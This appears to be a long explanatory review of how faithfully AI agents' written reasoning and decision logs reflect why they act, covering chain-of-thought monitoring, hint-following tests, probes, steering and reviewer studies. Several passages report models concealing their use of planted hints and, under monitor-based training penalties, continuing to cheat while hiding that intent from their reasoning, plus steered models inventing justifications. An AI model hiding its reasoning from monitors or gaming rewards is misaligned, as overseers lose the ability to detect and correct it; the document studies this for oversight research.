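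METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that use from the reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad the model uses for hard tasks, not necessarily a record of every step of its processing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the reasoning can reveal far more misbehavior than watching actions and outputs alone.

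Dhoot and colleagues tested the argument on newer models. Besides the simple hints, they used hints that the model had to decode, for example by doing modular arithmetic. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following these hints without mentioning them fell to about the no-hint rate. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed them, but nearly always wrote that it was doing so. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above the no-hint rate, though it received a different kind of puzzle from the others. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the result, which is that having to spell out a suspicious hint may make a model less willing to use it.

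Models differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need as the difference in accuracy between answering with reasoning and answering immediately. For multiplying large numbers, the difference was 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. More capable models can do more in a single pass, so an agent's successor may not need to write out its reasoning for the same task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found that models differ widely. On short reviews with conflicting cues, removing a step changed the answers of three models 28% to 35% of the time. A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, depended on its steps at least 66% of the time on every task, including one-word reviews.

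*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a transcript alone cannot show whether the model needed its reasoning, so testing this requires altering the reasoning. The shop's manager could have the agent decide 100 old complaints with its reasoning switched off. If the decision on a simple refund stays the same, as it probably will, the written reason is weak evidence of why the agent made that decision. The agent is more likely to make a mistake without written steps when it works out a partial refund on five items with different discounts and return dates, so those steps are better evidence of how it got its answer. This would fit the results of Project Ariadne, where reversing a step seldom changed a fact that the model could recall but often changed the result of a calculation.

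A model may need its written reasoning to reach the right answer even when that reasoning tells a reader little. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes models such as DeepSeek's R1 that mix nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning, then return to clear prose for the answer. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, so the models benefited from text that people could not follow. Legibility was worse on harder questions, where the model's need for written reasoning should make that reasoning most informative.

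### Rewarding reasons that look good

Rewarding an agent in training for writing good reasons can make those reasons less informative about why it acted. OpenAI tried a version of this, reported in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), by penalizing a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A little of this training made the model behave better. With too much, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intent in the reasoning.

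*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding safe-looking answers can make a model's reasoning look safe while the bad behavior continues, even when the reward ignores the reasoning. One cause is that the model generalizes from its answers to its reasoning. Another is that safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so training reinforces both.

The effect of training on a model's written reasoning depends on what the reward targets. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that reasoning has stayed legible in some experiments and degraded in others, and offers a way to predict which will happen. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied rewards for shorter reasoning, which target length but not content, and found that they do not always make the reasoning less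 faithful.

Dhoot and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After it had learned to imitate example responses, it followed planted hints most often but was also most open about doing so. It would often derive the right answer, note that it differed from the hint, and then give the hinted answer. The next stage trained it to favor the preferred response in a pair over the rejected one. The model then followed fewer hints but concealed more of them, by constructing an argument for the hinted answer and presenting it as its own. Later reinforcement learning did not restore the earlier openness. These results come from a single model family.

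A company that trains its agent on reviewers' approval of the reasons in its log would apply the same kind of pressure, since reviewers can judge only how convincing a reason is. Zhou and colleagues' method avoids this because its training labels come from removing the suggestion and rerunning the model. If the suggestion made no difference, the label is "none", even when citing the suggestion would have seemed natural.

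## Telling a misread fact from a bad choice

A decision model doesn't write out its reasons, so when it picks the wrong action, there is no written explanation to test. The model may have misread the file, for example by missing that the last action failed, or it may have read the file correctly and still chosen badly. A developer can reduce misreading by shortening the file or laying it out more clearly, but these changes won't help if the model already reads the file correctly.

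Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tried to separate misread facts from bad choices. They gave a model a saved state and asked for the next action. Separately, they asked it factual questions about the same state, to which they already knew the answers. These were side queries, so the answers did not affect the agent's actions.

### A household example

Many of the states come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug in the cabinet. The agent has found a dirty mug, picked it up and walked to the sink. An invented set of answers might look like this:

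| Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the agent? | At the sink | At the sink |
| What is it holding? | The mug | The mug |
| Did the last action succeed? | Yes | Yes |
| What should it do next? | Wash the mug | Go to the cabinet |

The model got every fact right but chose the wrong action. This is one of four possible outcomes, and Li, Krishnan and Padman attach a warning to each.

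| Facts | Action | What the outcome does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | That the model understood everything relevant |
| All right | Wrong | That the failure lies purely in the choice |
| Some wrong | Right | That the model took a shortcut, or that the misread fact mattered |
| Some wrong | Wrong | That the misread fact caused the wrong action |

The method works only if asking about the facts leaves the choice of action unchanged. Earlier tests that asked other questions alongside the choice suggest that this holds for Jev but is less certain for Clef. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked Jev 1,000 choice questions, both on their own and alongside up to 128 others, and the mean probability of the correct option changed by less than 0.0006.

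### How often the facts were right and the action wrong

The study used 19,663 states with factual questions. Nearly half came from ALFWorld, and most of the rest came from two other text simulations and simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The model always saw every action available to the agent.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested seventeen fast systems. Fourteen were decision models, and three were general language models scored by their likelihoods for the options. They added one reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, for reference. The six most accurate systems did as follows:

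| System | Right action | Every fact right | Share of wrong actions with every fact right | Right action when some fact was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.4% | 94.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 88.8% | 81% | 68% |
| Eikos-27B | 79.5% | 85.0% | 78% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 84.8% | 78% | 70% |
| Clef-27B | 77.7% | 83.3% | 76% | 68% |
| Jev | 76.3% | 83.3% | 73% | 62% |

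These systems had every measured fact right in 73% to 85% of the cases where they acted wrongly. That share depends partly on how often they read the facts correctly, not only on how they choose. Jev got every fact right in 83% of all states, so if misreading made no difference to its choices, about 83% of its wrong actions would have come with the facts right. The actual figure is lower because Jev chose wrongly more often when it had misread something (38% of the time) than when it hadn't (21%).

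Misreading is still too rare to explain most of Jev's errors. If Jev had chosen wrongly in 21% of the misread states, as it did in the others, its overall error rate would have fallen only from 23.7% to about 21%. The percentages also depend on which facts the questions cover. If they covered only where the agent was standing, nearly every error would count as one in which the facts were right.

A false statement in an agent's log is weak evidence that the action recorded beside it was wrong. In states where the systems in the table got at least one fact wrong, they still chose the right action 62% to 70% of the time (last column). On 300 coding tasks, Jev chose the right action every time but answered only 85% of the factual questions correctly.

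When the researchers replayed the errors in the three simulations, between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the listed answer. The problem was worst for GPT-6.1. Of the errors it made with every fact right, 34% in ALFWorld and 96% in TextWorld, a set of cooking games, were as good as the listed answer, so its 85% is a poor estimate. Mistakes in the factual answer key had the opposite effect. In 303 ALFWorld states, the key had the wrong location, which made correct readings look like misreadings. Leaving out the states with faulty keys raised Jev's share in ALFWorld from 66% to 71%.

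The errors also clustered. The fourteen fast systems that chose the right action more than half the time all got the facts right and the action wrong on the same 141 states. If each system's errors had fallen at random among similar states, they would not have overlapped like this. Faulty answer keys could also produce this pattern, but GPT-6.1 chose a listed answer in 40% of the 141 states, so the keys can't be wrong in all of them.

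Error counts also don't show how serious the errors are. In TextWorld, 20% of the errors the fast systems made after misreading a fact left the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of the errors they made after reading correctly. In ALFWorld, almost no errors of either kind made the task impossible.

### When the choice is to blame

Getting every fact right clears the model of misreading only if the questions covered what the decision needed. Compare the agent with the dirty mug to one that washed the mug earlier, wandered off and came back to the sink:

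| | Location | Holding | Last action | Mug washed? | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | Sink | Mug | Succeeded | No | Wash the mug |
| Second state | Sink | Mug | Succeeded | Yes | Go to the cabinet |

The three original questions fail the test because their answers are the same in both states, but the right actions differ. If the model goes to the cabinet with a dirty mug, it may have lost track of whether the mug was clean, and none of the questions covers that.

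Adding the question "Has the mug been washed?" separates the two states. Whenever the agent has this task and is at the sink with an unwashed mug, the right action is to wash it, whatever happened earlier. The four questions are therefore enough to determine the right action in those states, and a model that answers all four correctly but still heads for the cabinet has failed to use facts it could report.

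Li, Krishnan and Padman state the condition formally. Take a group *S* of states that share a goal, rules and correct factual answers, and let *G*(*s*) be the set of right actions in state *s*. The questions are sufficient for that group if

⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *s* in *S*

In words, at least one action must be right in every state of the group.

Comparing the states two at a time is not enough. Suppose the agent is still looking for a mug, has searched one of three drawers and has returned to the table. It should now open either of the other two drawers. Any two of the three possible states have a right action in common, but no action is right in all three, so the questions would have to include which drawer the agent has searched.

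A program can check the condition without running any model if it can list every possible state. This is feasible for a small simulation but not for patient files, where finding no counterexample in a sample proves little. The questions in the main study were not sufficient in general, so its 73% to 85% mixes bad choices with misreadings of facts that the questions didn't cover.

### Failing to combine the facts

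To remove that ambiguity, the researchers generated 1,200 states that meet the condition. Each contains four rules in order, a default action and a history that establishes eight facts. The model must follow the first rule that applies. Four of the facts determine which rule that is, and the other four are distractions that suggest other actions.

The online shop could have such a list, with a first rule to send any item over $100 to staff and a second to refund damage that the policy covers. A model that refunds a torn $120 backpack has skipped the first rule and applied the second, whose condition is met. If the model instead updates the customer's address because the message mentions a new one, it has followed a distraction.

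Jev answered the questions about the four deciding facts almost perfectly. It also chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts and the rules. But when it had to read the facts from the history and apply the rules at the same time, it was right only 79.1% of the time. Its 251 errors consisted of 125 skipped rules, 103 distractions and 23 cases where it took the default action although a rule applied.

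Adding the four correct facts to the history raised Jev's accuracy to 97.4%, while adding the four distractions lowered it to 75.1%. The researchers also tried two remedies that use only the model's own factual answers. In the first, they added those answers to the history and asked for the action again. In the second, they had ordinary code apply the rules to the answers.

| Model | Action chosen from the history | With its own answers added | Rules applied in code to its own answers |
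|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef-27B | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

The same outcome can have different causes in different models. Clef mostly followed distractions, and removing them raised its accuracy by 33 points. Gemma did not have this problem and scored 99.1% from the history. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8%. It had all four deciding facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors involved misreading a fact.

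### Facts and sub-goals in ordinary states

The remedy worked less well on ordinary benchmark states. In a sample of 2,783 states, giving Jev the correct answers to the factual questions raised its accuracy by 4.0 points, from 80.6%. Giving it its own answers added 2.1 points, and listing the questions without answers added 1.8. Most other systems gained similarly little from the correct answers, though two gained 8.6 and 10.1 points.

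The researchers then wrote about 26 more detailed questions for each of 644 ALFWorld states, including where the agent had last seen each object it needed and which places it had already searched. They also supplied the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance. Jev's accuracy was 71.6% without help. It rose by 5.3 points with the detailed facts, 16.3 with the sub-goal and 21.3 with both.

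The sub-goal also helped most other systems more than the detailed facts did. Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B gained slightly more from the answers to the original factual questions than from the sub-goal.

This suggests that Jev often lacks a plan, but the comparison is biased toward the sub-goal because each sub-goal was derived from the right action and gives away part of the answer. If the agent is at the sink with a dirty mug and the sub-goal is to process the object, washing it is almost the only option left. Jev also named the right sub-goal in only 66.8% of states, so it couldn't reliably supply this help for itself.

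GPT-6.1 named the listed sub-goal in only 35% of states, yet chose the right action in 95%, so its decisions evidently did not depend on the sub-goal as the researchers had defined it. In 37% of Jev's errors, it chose the wrong action even though it had identified both the facts and the sub-goal correctly when asked about them separately.

More information can also lower accuracy. In ALFWorld states where the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but not another, adding the detailed facts, which listed the unsearched places, cut Gemma's accuracy from 66% to 34%. Gemma went searching instead of fetching the object it had already found.

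### Facts that change without changing the action

The customer-service states provide the most direct evidence that a model can read a fact without acting on it. The researchers edited one field of a customer's record so that company policy required a different tool call. An edit might, for example, make a changeable ticket non-changeable. This method resembles the tests that remove or replace evidence, but the factual questions also show whether the model registered the edit.

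Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question correctly on all 374 edited states, but they often didn't act on what they had read. In a small set of 83 matched cases, they changed their tool call only 22% (Clef) to 57% (Qwen3.8-27B) of the time. Eikos-27B did best, at 72%, and never changed its call after an irrelevant edit.

The models do use the history in some tasks. In one set of ALFWorld states where the agent had to remember an earlier observation, removing the history cut Jev's accuracy from 87% to 14%. When TextWorld games gave unusual cooking rules, the strong systems followed them in 90% to 99% of states. How much a model relies on what it has read depends on the task, so a result from one kind of decision may not apply to another.

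Text-writing agents have the same problem. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and write down each week what they thought was going wrong. Each model identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, such as port congestion. Two of them still had higher costs than a simple ordering rule that did not use any of the warning signs.

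Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task needed and separately had them do it. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on answered that none were needed but called one anyway in 42% of cases. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe three cases in which an agent in a grid world correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it. They caution that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

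### Running Jev again after five days

Five days after the main run, Li, Krishnan and Padman asked Jev again for the next action in 2,783 of the states. It chose the same action in 2,681 of them (96.3%). The version name had not changed.

The rerun doesn't show why the other 102 actions changed. The new requests left out the factual questions that the original ones included, the company may have altered its service, and Jev's answers vary even when the request is the same. Rajput and colleagues' result makes the missing questions an unlikely cause. Ordinary variation is a more plausible one, at least where two options were nearly tied. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities moved by 0.012 on average between replays a median of 47 minutes apart.

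A reviewer can use the 3.7% as a rough baseline for how often results change on a repeat run. When the researchers gave Jev and three other strong systems their own factual answers, 2% to 4% of the previously right actions became wrong. Some of those actions might have become wrong even without the added answers.

### Records that list facts beside actions

Li, Krishnan and Padman call each factual question a probe, and write that "a correct probe answer does not prove that the model used that fact". They also state that the four outcomes do not show which internal computation produced an action.

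The tests covered single decisions on saved histories, not whole tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* let Jev choose every step, and Jev completed 35% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks and often repeated actions that had no effect. Asking Jev whether its last action had worked would help show whether it misreads the feedback or reads it correctly and repeats the action anyway.

Readers can easily draw the wrong inference from a decision record. In the log that Bao and colleagues designed, for example, answers to side queries can appear next to the action. Suppose the shop's log shows a refund and, beside it, a probability of 0.97 that the strap ripped within 30 days. The manager can conclude that the model was able to find this fact in the file, but not that the agent paid because of it. If the logged fact were wrong, she also could not conclude that it had caused a wrong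 payment.

She can test the connection by changing the date in the complaint to 45 days after the purchase and asking both questions again. If neither answer changes, the model may not have picked up the new date. If the factual answer changes but the refund does not, the model picked up the new date but did not act on it. If the refund changes by more than the repeat baseline, the date affected the decision.

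The shop can also build the agent so that the listed facts determine the action. The controller would check whether the damage occurred within 30 days, whether the policy covers it and whether the price is under $100, and it would pay only if all three conditions were met. The logged results would then be part of the rule-level account, as the allergy check was when Decision2Care changed an antibiotic. Someone must write the rules in advance, which is easy for a returns policy but much harder for choosing a patient's next scan.

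## Measuring the model's internal states

The tests described so far change what a model reads, or compare what it writes with what it does. Explaining an action in terms of the model's computation also requires measurements from inside the model. These measurements require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so they can't be made on a hosted model such as Jev.

### Hidden states, probes and features

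A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer uses as input. In the open model Llama-3.1-70B, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from a hidden state:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the online shop's agent ran on an open model, the manager could take several hundred old complaints, save the hidden state just before the agent decided each one, label each state by whether the agent paid, and fit *w* and *b*. She would then test the probe on complaints that were not used to fit it.

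The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into scores for the next token, and applies it to an earlier layer without any training. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model uses may never rank first.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess a label for it, such as "passwords".

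To test whether a feature affects the model's action, a researcher sets it to zero, lets the model continue, and checks whether the action changes more often than when she does the same to random features. She can also steer the model toward a particular action by adding a chosen set of numbers to its hidden state.

### Why a successful probe is not an explanation

The two invented models described earlier gave identical probabilities of embolism for each patient, but one used the patient's symptoms and the other used a hospital's stamp on the file. A probe could probably detect the stamp in the hidden states of both models, because both read it, even though only one used it to produce the probability.

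*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows this difference in a real model that judged whether statements were true. Removing features tied to both the probe and the model's answers flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from true to false, and changed the probe's reading by 0.05 on a relative scale. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed its reading by 0.24. Using the probe alone to judge which features were important would have picked out the wrong ones.

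Deleting a fact from a hidden state can also mislead. The fact is often readable from several parts of the state, so deleting the one direction that a probe found may leave the fact available to the model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after the deletion. If the new probe can still read the fact, an unchanged action doesn't show that the model ignored it. The paper also found that information was easiest to read several layers after the point where deleting it did the most damage, so the best layer for a probe is a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

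### Predicting tool calls and their risk

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built probes that could warn a bank of a bad tool call before it happens. They used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and a dataset of multi-step tool-calling conversations from NVIDIA. They cut each conversation just before an action, averaged the hidden states over the last 32 tokens, and converted them into sparse-autoencoder features. One probe predicted whether the step needed a tool. The other classified the upcoming call as low risk (looking something up), medium (writing a file) or high (changing a password, sending an email or running a command).

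| Accuracy on held-out steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, from features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, from raw hidden states | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, from features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, from raw hidden states | 94.0% | 96.3% |

About half of the steps needed a tool, so the first probe did much better than chance. The risk figures are less impressive, because a program that always answered "low" would have scored 89% and 87% on the steps used for the feature probes. Those probes still caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls with GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 with Gemma. Tatsat and Shater prefer features despite their lower accuracy because an auditor can inspect them.

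The labels for the first probe came from the dataset's correct next action, not from what the model did. On the held-out conversations, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe signaled a need in about 75% of these failures and in 74% of all the steps that needed a tool, so its output hardly depended on whether the model made the call. This makes the probe useful in an alarm for forgotten calls, but it detected what the task required rather than what the model had decided, which limits how well it can explain the model's actions.

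The risk probe may be responding largely to the topic. The strongest features for Gemma concerned passwords and logins, and many of the tools labeled high-risk handle them. In a trading conversation from another benchmark, the probe rated all five steps high-risk, although two of them only looked up an order or an account.

Tatsat and Shater set the top features to zero on ten steps per model and ran the probe again. Removing ten features changed 4 of the probe's 10 predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed 1 of 10 for Gemma. Removing random features had a negligible effect. But the model never ran on the altered states, so the experiment shows only which features the probe used. They leave to future work whether the same features control the tool call.

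A model can also act against a signal that a probe can read from its internal state. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded which tasks each of six models failed without a tool. A probe on the model's state before it responded predicted these failures with a ranking score of 0.89 to 0.96. Yet the smallest model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers used the probe's prediction to start the response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", calls fell by 38% across the models and accuracy fell by 1.7%.

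Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. "Know" may be too strong. A question about multiplying numbers in the trillions looks hard to anyone, and the hidden state may encode only that apparent difficulty. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) is more careful. Steering along a probe for the action changed whether models called a tool, but the probe for recognizing the need provides only correlational evidence, because no output can confirm that recognition.

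### Changing which tool the model calls

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the hidden states of eight open models to switch which tool they called. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the hidden state at the end of two or three requests that called for it. They then subtracted one tool's average from a second tool's and added the difference to the hidden state for a new request. Across the eight models, this switched the call to the second tool in 56% to 78% of 210 tool pairs. Random additions of the same size switched the call in at most three pairs.

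At the last layer, the addition mostly raised the score of the tool's name, and writing the first token of the name for the model worked at least as well, so the effect there is not evidence of how the model chooses. In the middle layers, however, when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the addition that raised the name's score, 92% to 100% of the switches remained in the three models they examined closely. The states in those layers evidently carry something that helps to select the tool.

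Their reading experiments show the risk of relying on probes alone. A separate text encoder, given only the request, identified the needed tool about as well as the model's hidden state did. To separate the model's choice from the meaning of the request, they shuffled the list of tools and kept the cases where the model's answer changed. The request was the same in both orders, so it couldn't predict which answer went with which order. Gemma 3 4B's last-layer state matched the answer actually given 172 times and the other answer 75 times. Qwen 3 4B's matched each answer 76 times, which is no better than chance.

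Successful steering shows that an internal state can control the tool call, but the model may have made its original choice without relying on that state.

### Choices that precede the written reasoning

If a model has chosen before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes' ranking score was above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

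The researchers then steered the models toward or away from a tool call, using 100 test cases for each. The strongest setting flipped between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's reasoning concludes that it cannot play music, and it replies that it can't. With steering, its reasoning includes the same mismatch but concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and it calls the tool to do so. Such justifications were common. Two AI judges found invented facts or intentions in 53 of the 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool and the judges agreed on how its reasoning had changed.

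The steering result is good evidence that written reasoning can defend a choice that something else caused, but weaker evidence that models normally choose before they reason. The steering continued while the model wrote, so it could have worked by changing the reasoning. The early predictions may also depend heavily on the prompt. If no available tool fits the request, a reader can guess the outcome before any reasoning. A text-only predictor like the one Wu and colleagues used would show how much of the prediction score comes from the prompt.

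When the prompt doesn't settle the choice, it seems to form later. Okcu and colleagues had GPT-OSS 20B navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick one of four moves. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, slightly above the 0.25 expected by chance, and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move stopped changing about halfway through (median 49%). In the 753 decisions where the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The second half of such reasoning is therefore a doubtful explanation of the move, but the first half may have shaped it.

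Altering that text had a large effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Editing the hidden states had much less effect. The researchers could predict how decided the model was from its states over the last 12 tokens, but steering those states toward a chosen move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the states entirely with those from another decision redirected 20.8% of cases. The signal they could read from the states reflected how decided the model was, not which move it preferred, so these failures don't prove that the model ignored that information.

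Researchers can also mistake a model's next word for a decision when they probe it partway through its reasoning. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. A probe identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on the same states to identify the final answer, was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Probes could identify the final answer only just before the model wrote it.

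Han and colleagues found the reverse with another model, task and probe, where they could read the final answer far better than the next mention. They recommend training probes for both targets at the same position, which would be a sensible minimum before anyone reports that a model had "already decided". The forced choices in the grid pass a similar check, since the preference for the eventual move rose just as much in reasoning that had not yet named any move as a choice.

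### Agents that settle early

An agent may fix on one interpretation in its first few steps and ignore later evidence. Mehta and Datta looked for an internal sign of this by comparing repeated runs (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026). A Llama-3.1-70B agent with search tools answered each of 100 HotpotQA questions ten times. They measured how similar the agent's hidden states at the fourth step were across the ten runs, using average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. They compared this with how much the number of steps varied between runs (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

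Questions with more similar internal states had less variable runs (correlation −0.35). The correlation was also negative in two other models (−0.65 and −0.36) and on a second set of questions (−0.83). Using ten partial runs per question, a monitor distinguished the most stable fifth of questions from the least stable fifth with a ranking score of 0.97. The score was 0.73 when it sorted all the questions into a stable half and a variable half.

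The correlation disappeared on hard questions (−0.02). Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent nearly always got right and 0.93 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a high similarity whether the agent was right to settle on its answer.

Most of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Runs that retrieve similar documents will have similar hidden states and behave similarly. The overlap in retrieved text predicted stability better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added nothing detectable. A reviewer could compute that overlap from an ordinary log, without access to the model.

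The researchers also tried to make the agent settle by telling it at the third step to commit to a strategy. For comparison, other runs received neutral filler of the same length or no added text.

| | Standard agent | Neutral filler | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variability in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

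The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler and by 15% compared with the standard agent, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve. The filler made the hidden states more similar without making the runs more stable, so hidden states can become more similar just because the runs share more text.

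### Internal studies of decision models

A decision model's internal states should be easier to study than a text-writing agent's, because a decision model answers in a single pass. Yet no published study appears to have used probes, sparse autoencoders or feature removal to work out how a decision model arrives at its probabilities. *What Can't Jev Decide?* tested 23 open configurations that answer the same kinds of question as Jev, and such a study could use them.

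The closest work concerns ordinary language models adapted to make decisions. *Learning to Decide, Not to Reason* (2026) trained a small addition that steers a model to answer without reasoning. With or without the addition, the answer was unreadable through the logit lens in the first two thirds of the layers and appeared only in the last one to six. The addition mainly amplified a signal already there. *FunDM* (2026) attached small decision-making components to an unmodified model and tested them before its final layer. Cheng and colleagues trained an attention probe on open decision models to look for relevant passages. These studies help locate answers and evidence, but they don't explain how a model turns a patient's history into a probability of 0.89 for cholecystitis.

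### Checking an internal finding against the input

Storing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B would take about 1.3 megabytes per token, with 80 layers and two bytes per number. A decision record doesn't have to include them, because a reviewer with the exact text and the same weights can recompute them later, including those from text the model wrote itself. But a probe or feature found in one version of a model may not work in the next.

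Suppose the shop's agent runs on an open decision model, and a feature labeled "customer demands money back" is active when the agent pays for the backpack. The manager suspects that this irrelevant demand raised the probability of payment. She can test this by deleting the sentence with the demand from the complaint and, separately, by leaving the sentence in and switching off the feature.

| Deleting the sentence | Switching off the feature | What she can conclude |
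|---|---|---|
| Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability | The sentence mattered, and the feature may carry its effect |
| Lowers the probability | No change | The sentence mattered, but its effect may travel by another route |
| No change | Lowers the probability | Something else activates the feature, or the edit disrupted the model |
| No change | No change | No sign of influence, unless other evidence compensated |

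In the first case, one more experiment would connect the two results. She deletes the sentence, sets the feature back to its original value, and asks again. If the probability returns to about 0.81, the feature is enough to reproduce the sentence's effect. She should also try randomly chosen features of similar strength. Finally, she should repeat the test on other complaints that word the sentence differently, since a feature that responds to one phrase may have little to do with demands for money.

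If the results at the two ends differ, she should base what she tells the customer on the result from changing the input. That result shows what would have happened with a different complaint, regardless of the feature's label.

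## Testing whether the record helps a reviewer

Most people who receive a decision record will read it and then approve or reject the agent's proposal, rather than delete sentences from the file or switch off features inside the model. For them, the record is informative if they can do something better with it than without it.

A hospital has to test a record's usefulness separately from its faithfulness, because an unfaithful record can still help a reviewer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a highlighting tool that helps its users although it has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A faithful record can also fail to help because it is too long or too technical, which is a real risk with 233 questions per patient.

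### Three tasks with known answers

Giving reviewers tasks whose answers an experimenter can check is a better test of whether a record helps them than asking if they found it helpful. Asking mostly measures whether they liked the record.

One such task is to predict what the agent would do on a changed case. The manager of the online shop reads the record of the backpack refund, then predicts whether the agent would still pay if the customer had cut the strap with scissors. The experimenter checks the prediction by running the agent on the changed complaint several times. This task comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it compares the prediction with the agent's own behavior. But people can often predict what a sensible agent will do without reading the record, so the changed cases should include some where the agent does something odd. The experimenter should score questions about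 rules separately, because anyone who has seen the $100 limit can answer them without knowing how the agent reads complaints.

Delaunay's test with planted code words had this form and used four language models as the readers. The fuller explanation clearly helped only two of them, so the benefit depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

An experimenter can also plant a fault in one step of a good run, for example by making the agent fetch the returns policy for the wrong product. Reviewers are then asked whether anything went wrong and where. Many of the runs should contain no fault, because otherwise a reviewer could seem accurate by flagging everything.

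The task most like daily work is deciding whether to accept the agent's proposal. The manager sees a complaint and a proposed refund, and the experimenter already knows whether the refund is right.

### When more trust is a benefit

Suppose the agent proposes 100 refunds, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. These invented figures show how two kinds of record might affect the manager's decisions:

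| | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 84 |
| Persuasive record | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 94 | 82 |
| Informative record | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 79 | 93 |

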